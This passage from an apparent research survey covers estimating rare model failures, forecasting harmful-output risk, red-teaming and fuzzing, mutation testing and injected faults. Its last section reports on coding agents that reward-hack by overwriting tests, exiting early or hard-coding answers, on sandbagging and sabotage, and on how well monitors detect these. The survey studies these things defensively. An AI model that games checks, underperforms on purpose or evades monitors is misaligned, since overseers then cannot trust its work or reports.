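### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Redwood's random test had too few failures to compare the classifiers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether developers can estimate the probability of a failure that is too rare to appear in their samples. They studied an event that a computer can check, rather than harmful text. The event occurs when a small language model reads random text of a specified kind and outputs one particular token next.

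They selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, but each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536).

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and then correct for the search with importance sampling, as DeepMind did with its simulated robots. Another, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), doesn't need any examples of the failure. It works as follows:

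1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the vector of internal activations from which it computes each answer.
2. Find the direction in which the smallest change would produce the target token. Split each vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b, so that a and b are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial vectors.
4. Calculate the share of these vectors that would produce the target token:

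estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces the token) / n².

Suppose a failure requires unusually high values of both a and b, each of which occurs independently in 1 of 10,000 inputs. The failure's probability is then 1 in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs will probably contain no failures, but it will contain about six or seven high values of each. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, of which about 43 are failures, and this matches the true rate.

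If high values of a and b tend to occur together or to exclude each other, the estimate will be wrong. Making a and b uncorrelated doesn't guarantee that they are independent.

The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimate differed from the true probability, calculated from the mean squared errors that Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
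|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Search that treats tokens separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Search that considers tokens together | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Search did best, but Wu and Hilton had corrected the results using a fit to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests without this correction. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input, so they estimated zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

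Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the activations in each of eight rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸. This method usually beat QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but QLD did better when underestimates counted much more, because it mostly overestimated. A developer mainly worried about missing a danger might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is usually less accurate.

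Search can also fail when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a given code would take an impractical amount of computation, but we can estimate the code's probability by treating the outputs as random.

All of these tests used small models and single tokens. Harmful behavior usually involves longer outputs, for which researchers have taken another approach.

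### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

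An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one false flag among their 10,000 answers. Olmo's result limits this concern, since it implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers on average.

Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast failures in deployment. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Developers can measure it for queries that have not yet produced a failure, for example by calculating how probable a particular harmful answer is. The method converts each p into a score,

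ψ = −log(−log p),

and takes the ten highest scores from the test set. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method fits the line

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

to those ten queries. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, gives reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

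For example, suppose that a developer tests 1,000 queries and the fitted line gives p = 0.01% for the one-in-100 query and p = 0.1% for the one-in-1,000 query. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter each time n increases tenfold:

| Number of queries | −log p of the riskiest query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
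| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Even if no single query is very risky, the total risk can be high. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is ten, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast p for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

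A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that used only the top ten. The riskiest queries in a small sample were therefore a better guide to the riskiest queries overall than typical queries, which were misleading.

Forecasts were more accurate in a second set of tests, where a model given varied instructions answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average error in p was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the unwanted answer more likely than not.

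### Users who search

These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues tested only users who don't adapt their queries to the model, and they note that real attackers may do so.

In the example above, a developer who expects 100,000 queries would forecast a maximum p of about 2%. A user who keeps the most promising queries and changes them step by step might reach one that random sampling would produce only once in a trillion tries. If the line held that far, p would be about 60%. The forecast would then be too low even though the line was right, because the number of queries would no longer determine how far into the tail users can get. The user may also find a kind of query that the test distribution never produces, and the line can't be used to predict p for such a query.

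Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, even without malicious intent, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* describes a test in which a model has instructions never to reveal a password. Most queries come from templates for extracting the password, but 0.32% come from a search that targeted this model. A test set of 44 queries contains no searched ones about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 queries contains at least one about 94% of the time. The forecast line therefore usually reflects only the template queries, and the forecast tends to be too low. Forecasts were also too low for all eleven models in a test on real user messages marked as toxic, so the problem isn't limited to artificial mixtures.

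The paper proves that the distributions of test and deployment queries can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. As a remedy, it proposes training the model until forecasts from small test sets become accurate. In the password test, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But the training data included queries found by search, so the result doesn't show that the method would work against kinds of attack that developers haven't discovered.

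Searching during testing has its own weaknesses. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones if testers look in the wrong place.

### How varied the failures are

Deliberately searching for a model's failures is called red-teaming. A monitor trained on the results needs examples of many kinds of failure, but red-teamers usually measure success by the share of attempts that work. By that measure, a method that exploits one weakness in 97 of 100 attempts scores higher than one that finds eleven different weaknesses in 100 attempts.

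Real methods show a similar contrast. *OpenRT* (2026), a collection of automated red-teaming methods, scores each method on how much its prompts differ from one another. The scores range from almost zero to 0.82. One method that scored only 0.17 succeeded in 97.5% of its attempts against GPT-5.2, while a more varied method succeeded in 11%. The paper recommends varied methods for discovering weaknesses and narrow ones for exploiting those already known.

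Many automated methods look for only one type of failure, according to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). The paper adds that researchers often pay too little attention to whether the failures are new, which makes it hard to tell a safer model from one that has merely adapted to known attacks. dmz had the same worry about Redwood's classifier.

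Red-teaming models that learn from their successes may produce less varied attacks over time, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever works. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites earlier findings that training language models on human feedback reduces the variety of their outputs, so it tracks the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate. Other researchers have tried to prevent this loss of variety by rewarding attacks that differ from previous ones.

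*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. It succeeded more often than human red-teamers on a set of tasks where an AI agent reads text containing someone else's hidden instructions, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show it is better than people in general. They also found its attacks very diverse, though they judged this by inspection.

What human searchers find depends on their habits and instructions. Redwood asked its contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and dmz attributes the many borderline examples they produced to this instruction. Redwood's researchers used different strategies with the same tool and found more graphic failures.

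Random sampling avoids such habits, but it mostly finds common failures. In Redwood's test, it found two or three misses per classifier, too few to show how varied each classifier's failures were. A large collection of failures found by search can also be less varied than its size suggests. Redwood's biggest set of training examples from search, about 12,500 snippets, consisted of paraphrases of snippets that contractors had already written.

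## Software: injected faults, fuzzing and real bugs

Software testers have worked with artificial failures for decades, and many programs have public records of real bugs to compare with the artificial ones. The two main techniques are searching for bugs already in a program and inserting faults to see whether the tests detect them.

The usual way to search for bugs is fuzzing, running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google has fuzzed software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. By 2020 this had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects.

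Most modern fuzzers start with a few example inputs, called seeds, and change them at random. If a changed input makes the program do something new, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes fuzzers by what they observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only whether the program crashed, while a gray-box fuzzer also records which parts of the code ran. White-box fuzzers analyze the code itself.

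Black-box fuzzing is close to pure random perturbation, while gray-box fuzzing is a mild form of search. Gray-box fuzzing favors inputs that reach new code, and a bug can cause a crash only if the code containing it runs. It does not measure how near the program is to crashing.

### A bug behind a four-byte string

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury explain the difference in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* with a tiny program that crashes only on the input "bad!". The program checks the characters in order and stops at the first mismatch. Each character is one byte with 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible four-character inputs. A fuzzer that guesses whole strings at random needs that many tries on average.

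A gray-box fuzzer can change one character at a time and keep any string that passes one more check. It picks the right position with probability 1/4 and the right value with probability 1/256, so each step takes 1,024 tries on average. The four steps together take 4,096 tries, about a million times fewer than blind guessing.

This figure is for a fuzzer that always works on its most advanced string and moves on as soon as it makes progress. AFL, a widely used gray-box fuzzer, instead gives each saved input a roughly constant and often large number of tries. With 65,536 tries per input, it would need about 262,000 tries in all. Böhme and colleagues modified AFL to give each new input only a few tries at first, and to give more tries to inputs that take rarely used paths through the code. In 24-hour tests on a set of programming tools, the modified version found six previously unreported vulnerabilities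 about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed in eight runs. Both versions change inputs in the same ways, so AFL would probably have found those three eventually.

If the program compared all four characters at once, the gray-box fuzzer could not detect partial progress and would do little better than blind guessing. How hard a failure is to find therefore depends on both the failure and the kind of search.

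### The rising cost of each new bug

Böhme and Falk asked how many more bugs a fuzzer finds with more machines. They ran AFL and another gray-box fuzzer on nearly 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. They estimated the effect of adding machines by treating a run on twice as many machines as the same run at twice the speed.

Under that assumption, finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines. Finding each new bug, however, required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. In a set of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, the number of vulnerabilities found rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines.

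A simple model of black-box fuzzing explains why. If a random input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

If each input has probability pᵢ of triggering a bug, the bug usually appears once the number of inputs, n, reaches about 1/pᵢ. Suppose one bug appears in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, another in 1 of 10,000, another in 1 of 100,000, and so on. Each bug then takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before. Finding the first three again takes a few hundred thousand inputs, and a tester can do that faster by adding machines.

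The computing power needed grows this way only if the bugs' probabilities span many orders of magnitude. It would not if all bugs were equally likely or only one were left. A wide spread seems common in practice. When Böhme and colleagues ran AFL on one program for ten minutes, 30% of the paths through the code were taken by a single input each, while 10% were taken by 1,000 to 100,000 inputs each. For some programs, the computing power needed rose even faster than the model predicts. On Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

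A fuzzer can report many crashes that come from only a few bugs. Fuzzers often count crashes as "unique" if the crashing inputs ran different combinations of code. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 such crashes from one program, then applied the developers' later fixes and found that nine fixes resolved all of them. A monitor trained on this collection would have tens of thousands of examples of only about nine underlying faults.

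Böhme and Falk illustrate what the rising demand for computing power means for security. Suppose Google no longer finds new bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five. Once developers have fixed those, an attacker with 250 million machines should find at most five more in a month.

But this attacker runs the same fuzzer as Google. Security specialists who commented on the paper pointed out that how hard a bug is to find isn't fixed. One noted that better feedback and better ways of changing inputs can reduce the effort needed by orders of magnitude. In the four-byte example, a better method did as much as a million extra machines.

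### The risk that remains when nothing has crashed

A fuzzer may run for days without finding a bug. In Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, a method from ecology serves to estimate the remaining risk. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't seen. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an animal, and each path through the code to a species. If f₁ paths have occurred exactly once in n inputs, the probability that the next input takes a new path is approximately

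f₁ / n.

Each of those f₁ inputs took a path that no other input took, so it would still have found a new path if it had come last. Their share of all inputs is therefore a reasonable estimate of the probability that the next input will take a new path. Böhme also counts a crash as a new species, which makes the estimate an upper limit on the probability that the next input reveals an undiscovered bug.

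The table shows Böhme's estimates for AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images. AFL found no crashes in a week.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

If these inputs were independent random draws, the absence of crashes in 124.8 million of them would put the probability of a crash below about 1 in 40 million per input, with 95% confidence. But AFL keeps moving toward new code, so inputs from the first hour reveal little about the code it will reach later. Counting rare paths at least indicates whether the fuzzer is still finding new paths.

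AFL's changing behavior also affects Böhme's estimates, because the theory behind them assumes a fixed distribution. The estimates were fairly accurate in tests on six programs, but they can miss sudden changes. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The method predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The estimated share of paths found was also too high after 24 hours. It implied a total of about 5,200 paths, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

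A more basic limit is that the estimate applies only to inputs this fuzzer can generate from its seeds. Suppose a tester runs 100 million blind guesses on the four-byte program. Strings that start with "bad" but end in a different character will turn up about six times, and there is a 98% chance that "bad!" won't turn up. Most likely, no path will have occurred exactly once, so the estimated risk will be zero. That is almost correct for the next blind guess, which has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of causing a crash. But an attacker who can read the code will type "bad!" on the first try. Forecasts of rare model outputs have the same limit when users search for harmful answers.

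The estimate also leaves out failures that the tester cannot detect. A program can corrupt its own memory and keep running, so Böhme used AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it makes certain memory errors. If a program only returns a wrong answer, it will not crash and AddressSanitizer will not stop it.

### Mutants and the coupling effect

Testers check how good their tests are by making mutants, which are copies of a program with one small fault each. Suppose a shop's software gives free delivery on orders of $50 or more. A mutant might give it only on orders of more than $50. A test with a $60 order passes on both versions, but a test with an order of exactly $50 catches the mutant. The share of mutants that a set of tests catches is its mutation score.

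Real bugs are often more complicated than a changed symbol. Testers who use mutants rely on the coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed in 1978. According to this hypothesis, tests sensitive enough to catch all simple errors will also catch more complex ones.

The evidence from ordinary software is favorable. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) summarizes three earlier studies. In 2014, Just and colleagues found that mutation scores in several Java projects correlated significantly with how well the tests detected real faults. A 2021 study at Google found that tests written to catch mutants also caught real bugs in products, and a 2022 study found strong coupling between mutants and real faults across a larger set of projects and faults.

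Even with a correlation, there may be real faults that no mutant resembles. If a programmer forgets to handle refunds, for instance, there is no refund code for a mutation to change. Tests could catch every mutant of this program without revealing that refunds don't work.

Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, recommend mutants for comparing fuzzers because they consider other collections of bugs biased. When engineers plant bugs by hand, they choose the kinds of bug they expect, in the places they expect them. Collections of reported bugs favor tools that find the kinds of bug people already know how to find. These collections also contain fewer and fewer of the bugs that popular fuzzers find easily, because developers use those fuzzers before releasing a program. Mutation makes small changes throughout the code, including places that fuzzers can't easily reach.

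Evaluating fuzzers with mutants removes the bias of choosing bugs by hand, but it assumes that faulty programs are usually only a few small edits away from correct ones. Gopinath and colleagues cite studies that support this assumption for programmers' mistakes. They also found only one published paper that had used mutants to evaluate fuzzing, so in 2022 there was little direct evidence on how well the approach works.

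### Injected bugs near easily reached code

Researchers have often compared fuzzers using bugs injected by LAVA, which works quite differently from mutation. LAVA follows a program as it processes a sample input and looks for input bytes that barely affect what the program does. It then adds a check to the code that runs on that input, which causes a crash if those bytes have a particular value. This guarantees that an input can trigger each bug, but LAVA can add bugs only to code that the sample input reaches.

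Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested whether injected bugs are a good substitute for real ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with injected bugs, most of them from LAVA, using more than 83 years of processor time. Three of the programs also contained a total of 50 publicly reported "organic" bugs, which programmers had introduced by accident. The fuzzers found thousands of injected bugs but none of the 50 organic ones.

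Part of the difference comes from where the bugs are. Bundt and colleagues define a program's main path as the steps from one block of code to the next that fuzzers typically discovered within an hour. In the three programs with known organic bugs, 172 of 204 injected bugs were at most one step from the main path. In one of them, a program that identifies file types, all the injected bugs were that close, but a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions off the main path to reach two of the organic bugs. In the database program SQLite, inputs that trigger the known organic bugs run through 10,454 blocks of code, 34% of which the fuzzers never reached.

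However, the test setup made many of the organic bugs hard or impossible for the fuzzers to find. Most of the organic bugs cause memory errors that are hard to notice without a tool like AddressSanitizer, which the researchers did not use. In another program, tcpdump, all 17 organic bugs with known triggering inputs appear only with command-line options that the experiments didn't include, so the fuzzers could not have triggered them. In a separate experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four organic bugs in the file-type program.

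The organic bugs were also unusual. Developers had already tested these programs extensively and fixed many of the easy-to-find bugs, so those that remained were harder to find than average. Bugs in newly written code might be closer to the injected ones, but for mature programs, LAVA's bugs clearly make fuzzers look better than they are.

Making the injected bugs more complicated helped less than one might expect. Some of them cause a crash only if three values from the input satisfy an equation such as

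xy − z = C,

where C is a constant. Several fuzzers got around this by setting two of the values to 0 or 1, which leaves an equation with a single unknown. With x = y = 0, for example, only z = −C remains.

Giving AFL a list of constants from the program's code was even more effective. AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs on its own and 655 with the list, because many of LAVA's bugs compare part of the input with a four-byte constant stored in the program. Organic bugs usually don't depend so directly on a stored constant, so a developer who tested only on LAVA's bugs could greatly overestimate how much the list helps find real ones. dmz had a similar worry about Redwood's injury classifier, which may have learned features peculiar to its contractors' examples.

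The fuzzer QSYM, which solves equations to get past such checks, found the most injected bugs in 10 of 16 programs. None of the eight fuzzers found any organic bugs, so it remains unknown whether QSYM would also find the most of those.

These results are compatible with the coupling effect. The Java studies tested whether tests that catch one kind of fault also catch another, while Bundt and colleagues examined how hard it is to generate an input that triggers each kind. A test that runs code deep inside SQLite might catch both a mutant and a real bug there, but a fuzzer can find most of LAVA's bugs without running that code. Whether an injected fault is a good substitute for a real bug can therefore depend as much on its location as on its form.

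### Faults injected into neural networks

In ordinary software, the fault is in the code a programmer wrote. A neural network's behavior also depends on its training, so a tester can inject faults by changing the training program or data and training a new network, or by damaging the weights of a trained one. Damaging the weights is quicker and closer to random perturbation. In December 2025, Ahmed and colleagues compared both kinds of mutant with real bugs.

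They collected 86 reproducible bugs from four public collections. Nineteen were in training data, such as missing values or wrong labels, and 67 were in training programs, such as an unsuitable loss function or learning rate. For each bug they trained the faulty version and the corrected version. They then made mutants of the corrected version:

- Faults injected before training included wrong labels, missing data, a different loss function and a lower learning rate.
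- Faults injected after training included random noise in the weights, shuffled weights, disabled neurons, and removed or duplicated layers.

Because training is partly random, they trained each version five times. An input reveals a fault in one of these runs if the corrected network classifies it correctly and the faulty one doesn't. Write m(t) for the share of runs in which input t reveals the mutant's fault, and b(t) for the same share with the real bug. The study uses two measures, summed over all test inputs:

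coupling strength = Σ min(m(t), b(t)) / Σ m(t)

overlap = Σ min(m(t), b(t)) / Σ max(m(t), b(t)).

Coupling strength is roughly the share of the mutant's failures that the real bug also causes. Overlap is the number of failures that both cause, divided by the number that either causes. Suppose a real bug always causes errors on the same 20 pictures. A mutant that fails on five of those pictures and no others has a coupling strength of 1 but an overlap of 0.25. A mutant that fails on all 20 and on 20 others scores 0.5 on both measures.

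The table shows how many of the 86 bugs each kind of mutant matched best, judged by the median over all mutants of that kind. The researchers damaged trained weights once with the software's default settings and once with a range of strengths.

| Kind of mutant | Highest median coupling | Highest median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injected before training | 56 | 64 |
| Trained network damaged, default settings | 9 | 1 |
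| Trained network damaged, range of strengths | 21 | 21 |

Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for the faults injected before training, which makes the lead of those faults look larger. For seven bugs, both measures were close to zero for most mutants, often because the networks were perfectly accurate on the test data with or without an injected fault. Some of the 56 and 64 may be ties of this kind. But faults injected before training also did better on both measures in a statistical test that compared the medians directly, without the tie rule. The advantage was medium to large for coupling and large for overlap.

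Even the better mutants resembled real bugs only partly. Most types of fault injected before training had a median coupling strength between about 0.5 and 0.6, and a median overlap between 0.15 and 0.25. For a mutant with a coupling strength of 0.55 and an overlap of 0.2, the two formulas imply that the real bug causes about 2.3 times as many failures as the mutant, and that the mutant reproduces only about a quarter of the bug's failures.

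Neither kind of mutant reproduced bugs in training data well, and overlap for these bugs stayed below 0.4. Existing mutation software can delete examples or change labels, but it does not closely imitate the mix of duplicates, outliers and missing values found in real data.

The coupling figures have no clear baseline. If a real bug makes a network fail on half of all test pictures, the network will also fail on about half of the pictures that an unrelated mutant gets wrong, so the bug and the mutant would have a coupling strength of about 0.5 by chance. This chance overlap raises the figures for both kinds of mutant, so it doesn't explain why one did better, but it makes a figure of 0.5 or 0.6 weaker evidence of resemblance than it seems.

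Overlap has a different problem, since it depends on how much damage a mutant does. The software that damaged trained networks kept only mutants above a quality threshold, which excluded the most severe ones. If a mutant fails on 10% of test pictures and a network with a real bug fails on 50%, their overlap can't exceed 0.2, even if the buggy network fails on every picture the mutant does. The advantage in overlap may therefore partly reflect which mutants the software discarded. Coupling strength has no such ceiling, so it is probably the fairer comparison.

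It is also unclear whether the stage of injection made the difference. The faults injected before training came from DeepCrime, which based them on mistakes that programmers had reported in online forums, project records and interviews. The damage to trained weights was not based on reported mistakes. Faults injected before training may do better because the network adapts to them during training, as it does with a real bug, or because they were modeled on real bugs. Researchers could separate the two explanations by injecting arbitrary faults before training and comparing them with DeepCrime's.

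Earlier studies found that injecting faults before training took roughly 60 to 150 times as long as damaging a trained model, because every mutant must be trained separately. Among the faster methods, disturbing weights or neurons came closer to real bugs than removing or duplicating whole layers. Ahmed and colleagues suggest combining a few faults injected before training with many injected afterward.

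The study did not train a monitor on any of the mutants. Low overlap means a mutant and a real bug mostly fail on different inputs, but a monitor might still detect something the failures have in common. For example, some of Wahyudi and colleagues' detectors for container photographs worked well even though the painted defects barely resembled real damage.

### Mistakes and faults that selection favors

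The real bugs in these studies were programmers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong loss function, and nobody designed them to get past a test. Whether the tests catch such a bug depends largely on how good the tests are. The evidence for the coupling effect comes from mistakes of this kind.

Selecting programs that pass a set of tests concentrates the faults that those tests miss. Suppose the tests catch 95% of faulty programs, so a programmer's mistake has a 5% chance of going unnoticed. Now suppose an automatic repair tool generates candidate programs until one passes, and 10% of its candidates are correct. Of every 1,000 candidates, the 100 correct ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 faulty ones. About 31% of the programs the tool delivers are therefore faulty, and the tests miss the fault in every one of them. On a harder task, where only 1% of candidates are correct, 83% of the delivered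 programs are faulty.

The tool in this example only generates programs and selects among them. If developers also trained it on the programs that passed, it would learn to produce more of the faults that the tests miss. Tests with a high mutation score would still miss fewer faults, but the score would no longer indicate how often the delivered programs fail. The mutants that the tests miss are more informative here than the ones they catch, because they show which kinds of faults could get through selection.

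An attacker who looks for bugs in finished software applies selection at a later stage. The bug is still a programmer's mistake, but the attacker chooses the input that triggers it. A bug that almost no ordinary input would trigger may cause no trouble for years until an attacker uses it.

Twenty of the 86 bugs in Ahmed and colleagues' collection come closer to optimization drift because they involve the loss function, the score that training tries to minimize. With the wrong loss function, training pushes the network toward the wrong goal, as it does with a flawed proxy reward. But these bugs were in the collection because someone noticed that the network performed badly. A policy that exploits its reward can score very well on the measure its developers are watching, so there may be no bug report to collect.

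## AI coding agents: staged cheating and cheating learned in training

Coding agents write and run programs, and developers often train them with reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing automated tests. Like the repair tool in the last example, this training favors whatever passes, and some agents learn to cheat, for instance by overwriting the tests. Pan and colleagues' tests in traffic and epidemic control were small, but researchers who study coding agents have thousands of labeled transcripts, which record an agent's messages and commands. The cheating in them comes from three sources:

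- Researchers write the cheating themselves or have a language model write it to order.
- Researchers tell a model to cheat, or hint at how to do it, and record what it does.
- Training rewards cheating, and the model learns to do it.

Only learned cheating is optimization drift. Staged cheating resembles random perturbation because the choice of cheat doesn't depend on what training rewards, though it isn't strictly random, since someone made that choice.

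Examples of agents cheating without being told to are scarce. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts from 21 models in its MALT dataset and found only 103 runs with such cheating. METR searched for unusual scores and suspicious keywords, so these runs are probably easier to notice than the average case of unprompted cheating.

METR also told models to misbehave. This produced 1,505 transcripts of sabotage and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), but it did not work well for reward hacking. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were following instructions, so METR had another model edit those remarks out. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious.

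METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate. Most of the reward hacking was natural and most of the sandbagging was prompted, but these are different behaviors, so the figures don't show that natural misbehavior is easier to catch. One weaker monitor gave the lowest possible suspicion score to an agent that had altered the clock used to time its program.

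### TRACE: cheating written to order

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* introduced a fully staged collection, TRACE, in January 2026. It has 517 transcripts, 268 with cheating and 249 without, and covers 54 kinds of cheating in ten categories. The researchers made them as follows:

1. They gave Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, a description of one kind of cheating.
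2. The model searched the web for real incidents and wrote a conversation between a user and a coding agent in which the cheating emerges gradually. The instructions asked for realism and subtlety.
3. For the harmless transcripts, the model wrote conversations in which a particular cheat is absent but a reader has to think carefully to be sure.
4. Automated checks made a first selection, and three software engineers reviewed the rest. They accepted about 81%.

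The transcripts average 26 messages. The agents in them never earned a reward by cheating, so how often each cheat appears depends on the researchers' list and the reviewers' choices.

The researchers then asked six language models to find the cheating. GPT-5.2 did best, with a detection rate of 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The detection rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for cheating and one for harmless transcripts, rather than the share of cheating caught. An F1 score combines the share of a detector's positive answers that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

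Random guessing would score about 50% on a set this evenly balanced. A detector that caught only 12% of the cheating and raised no false alarms would score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 performed much like this when it read transcripts one at a time, raising no false alarms but detecting very few cases. The low scores may therefore partly reflect a high threshold for flagging cheating.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a different prompt and mostly cheaper models. Four of the models were 76% to 83% accurate on TRACE and MALT combined, with AUROCs of 79% to 90%. They were 88% to 96% accurate on the other four collections compared, which don't consist of long transcripts of agents using tools.

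TRACE's detectors did worse on cheats that depend on the meaning of the task than on syntactic ones, which are visible in the form of the code. When they detected a cheat, they classified it correctly about 60% to 95% of the time for syntactic cheats such as editing a test, and 0% to 40% of the time for cheats such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. These percentages do not measure how many cheats the detectors missed.

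A detector can recognize some cheats from the code alone, such as a test that compares a value with itself, which is useless in any program. Other cheats also depend on what the user wanted, since looking up a solution online may be sensible in ordinary work but cheating in an exam. TRACE's detectors often missed a cheat because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or because the agent had openly described what it did. They also classified some cheats as mere poor engineering. People did well on both kinds of cheat, although the reviewers had rejected more of the generated examples in the subjective categories, where the labels may be less certain.

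### Impossible tests and hints

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, combined staging and training to produce cheating. They took 103 coding problems and changed the tests so that a correct program would fail. A model could still pass by making the program exit before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers, and the instructions contained hints about these tricks. Jose and Stastny then trained Llama-3.3-70B on the problems with reinforcement learning. In some runs the model never learned to cheat, but in the others it was cheating nearly 100% of the time by the end.

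Training made this cheating common, so in that sense it is real optimization drift. But the model got the tricks from hints, and honest solutions earned no reward because the tests were wrong. Training lasted only 24 steps with four problems each, which is too short for the model to discover a trick it would almost never try by itself. In ordinary training, honest solutions also earn rewards, and a model has to find the loophole without help. A monitor trained on Jose and Stastny's examples would learn how a model carries out two known tricks, but not which tricks it would find unaided.

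Cheating learned with a hint may also depend on the hint. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models with a one-sentence hint in the prompt, and both learned to exploit a loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed the hint, the cheating almost disappeared. A detector trained on such runs could respond to signs of the hint.

A model may also have learned to cheat before an experiment begins. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore used models from late 2024, before developers routinely trained models on automatically checked tasks, so any cheating is more likely to come from the training under study.

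Models that cheat in similar ways can also behave very differently in other tests. Jose and Stastny trained some models with a prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable. These models cheated too, but in tests of other misbehavior, such as blackmail and framing a colleague, they scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Models that learned to cheat without that prompt scored worse.

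In another condition, the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more in the other tests than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents, a difference that even a perfect cheating detector would not reveal.

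### Detectors tested on learned cheating

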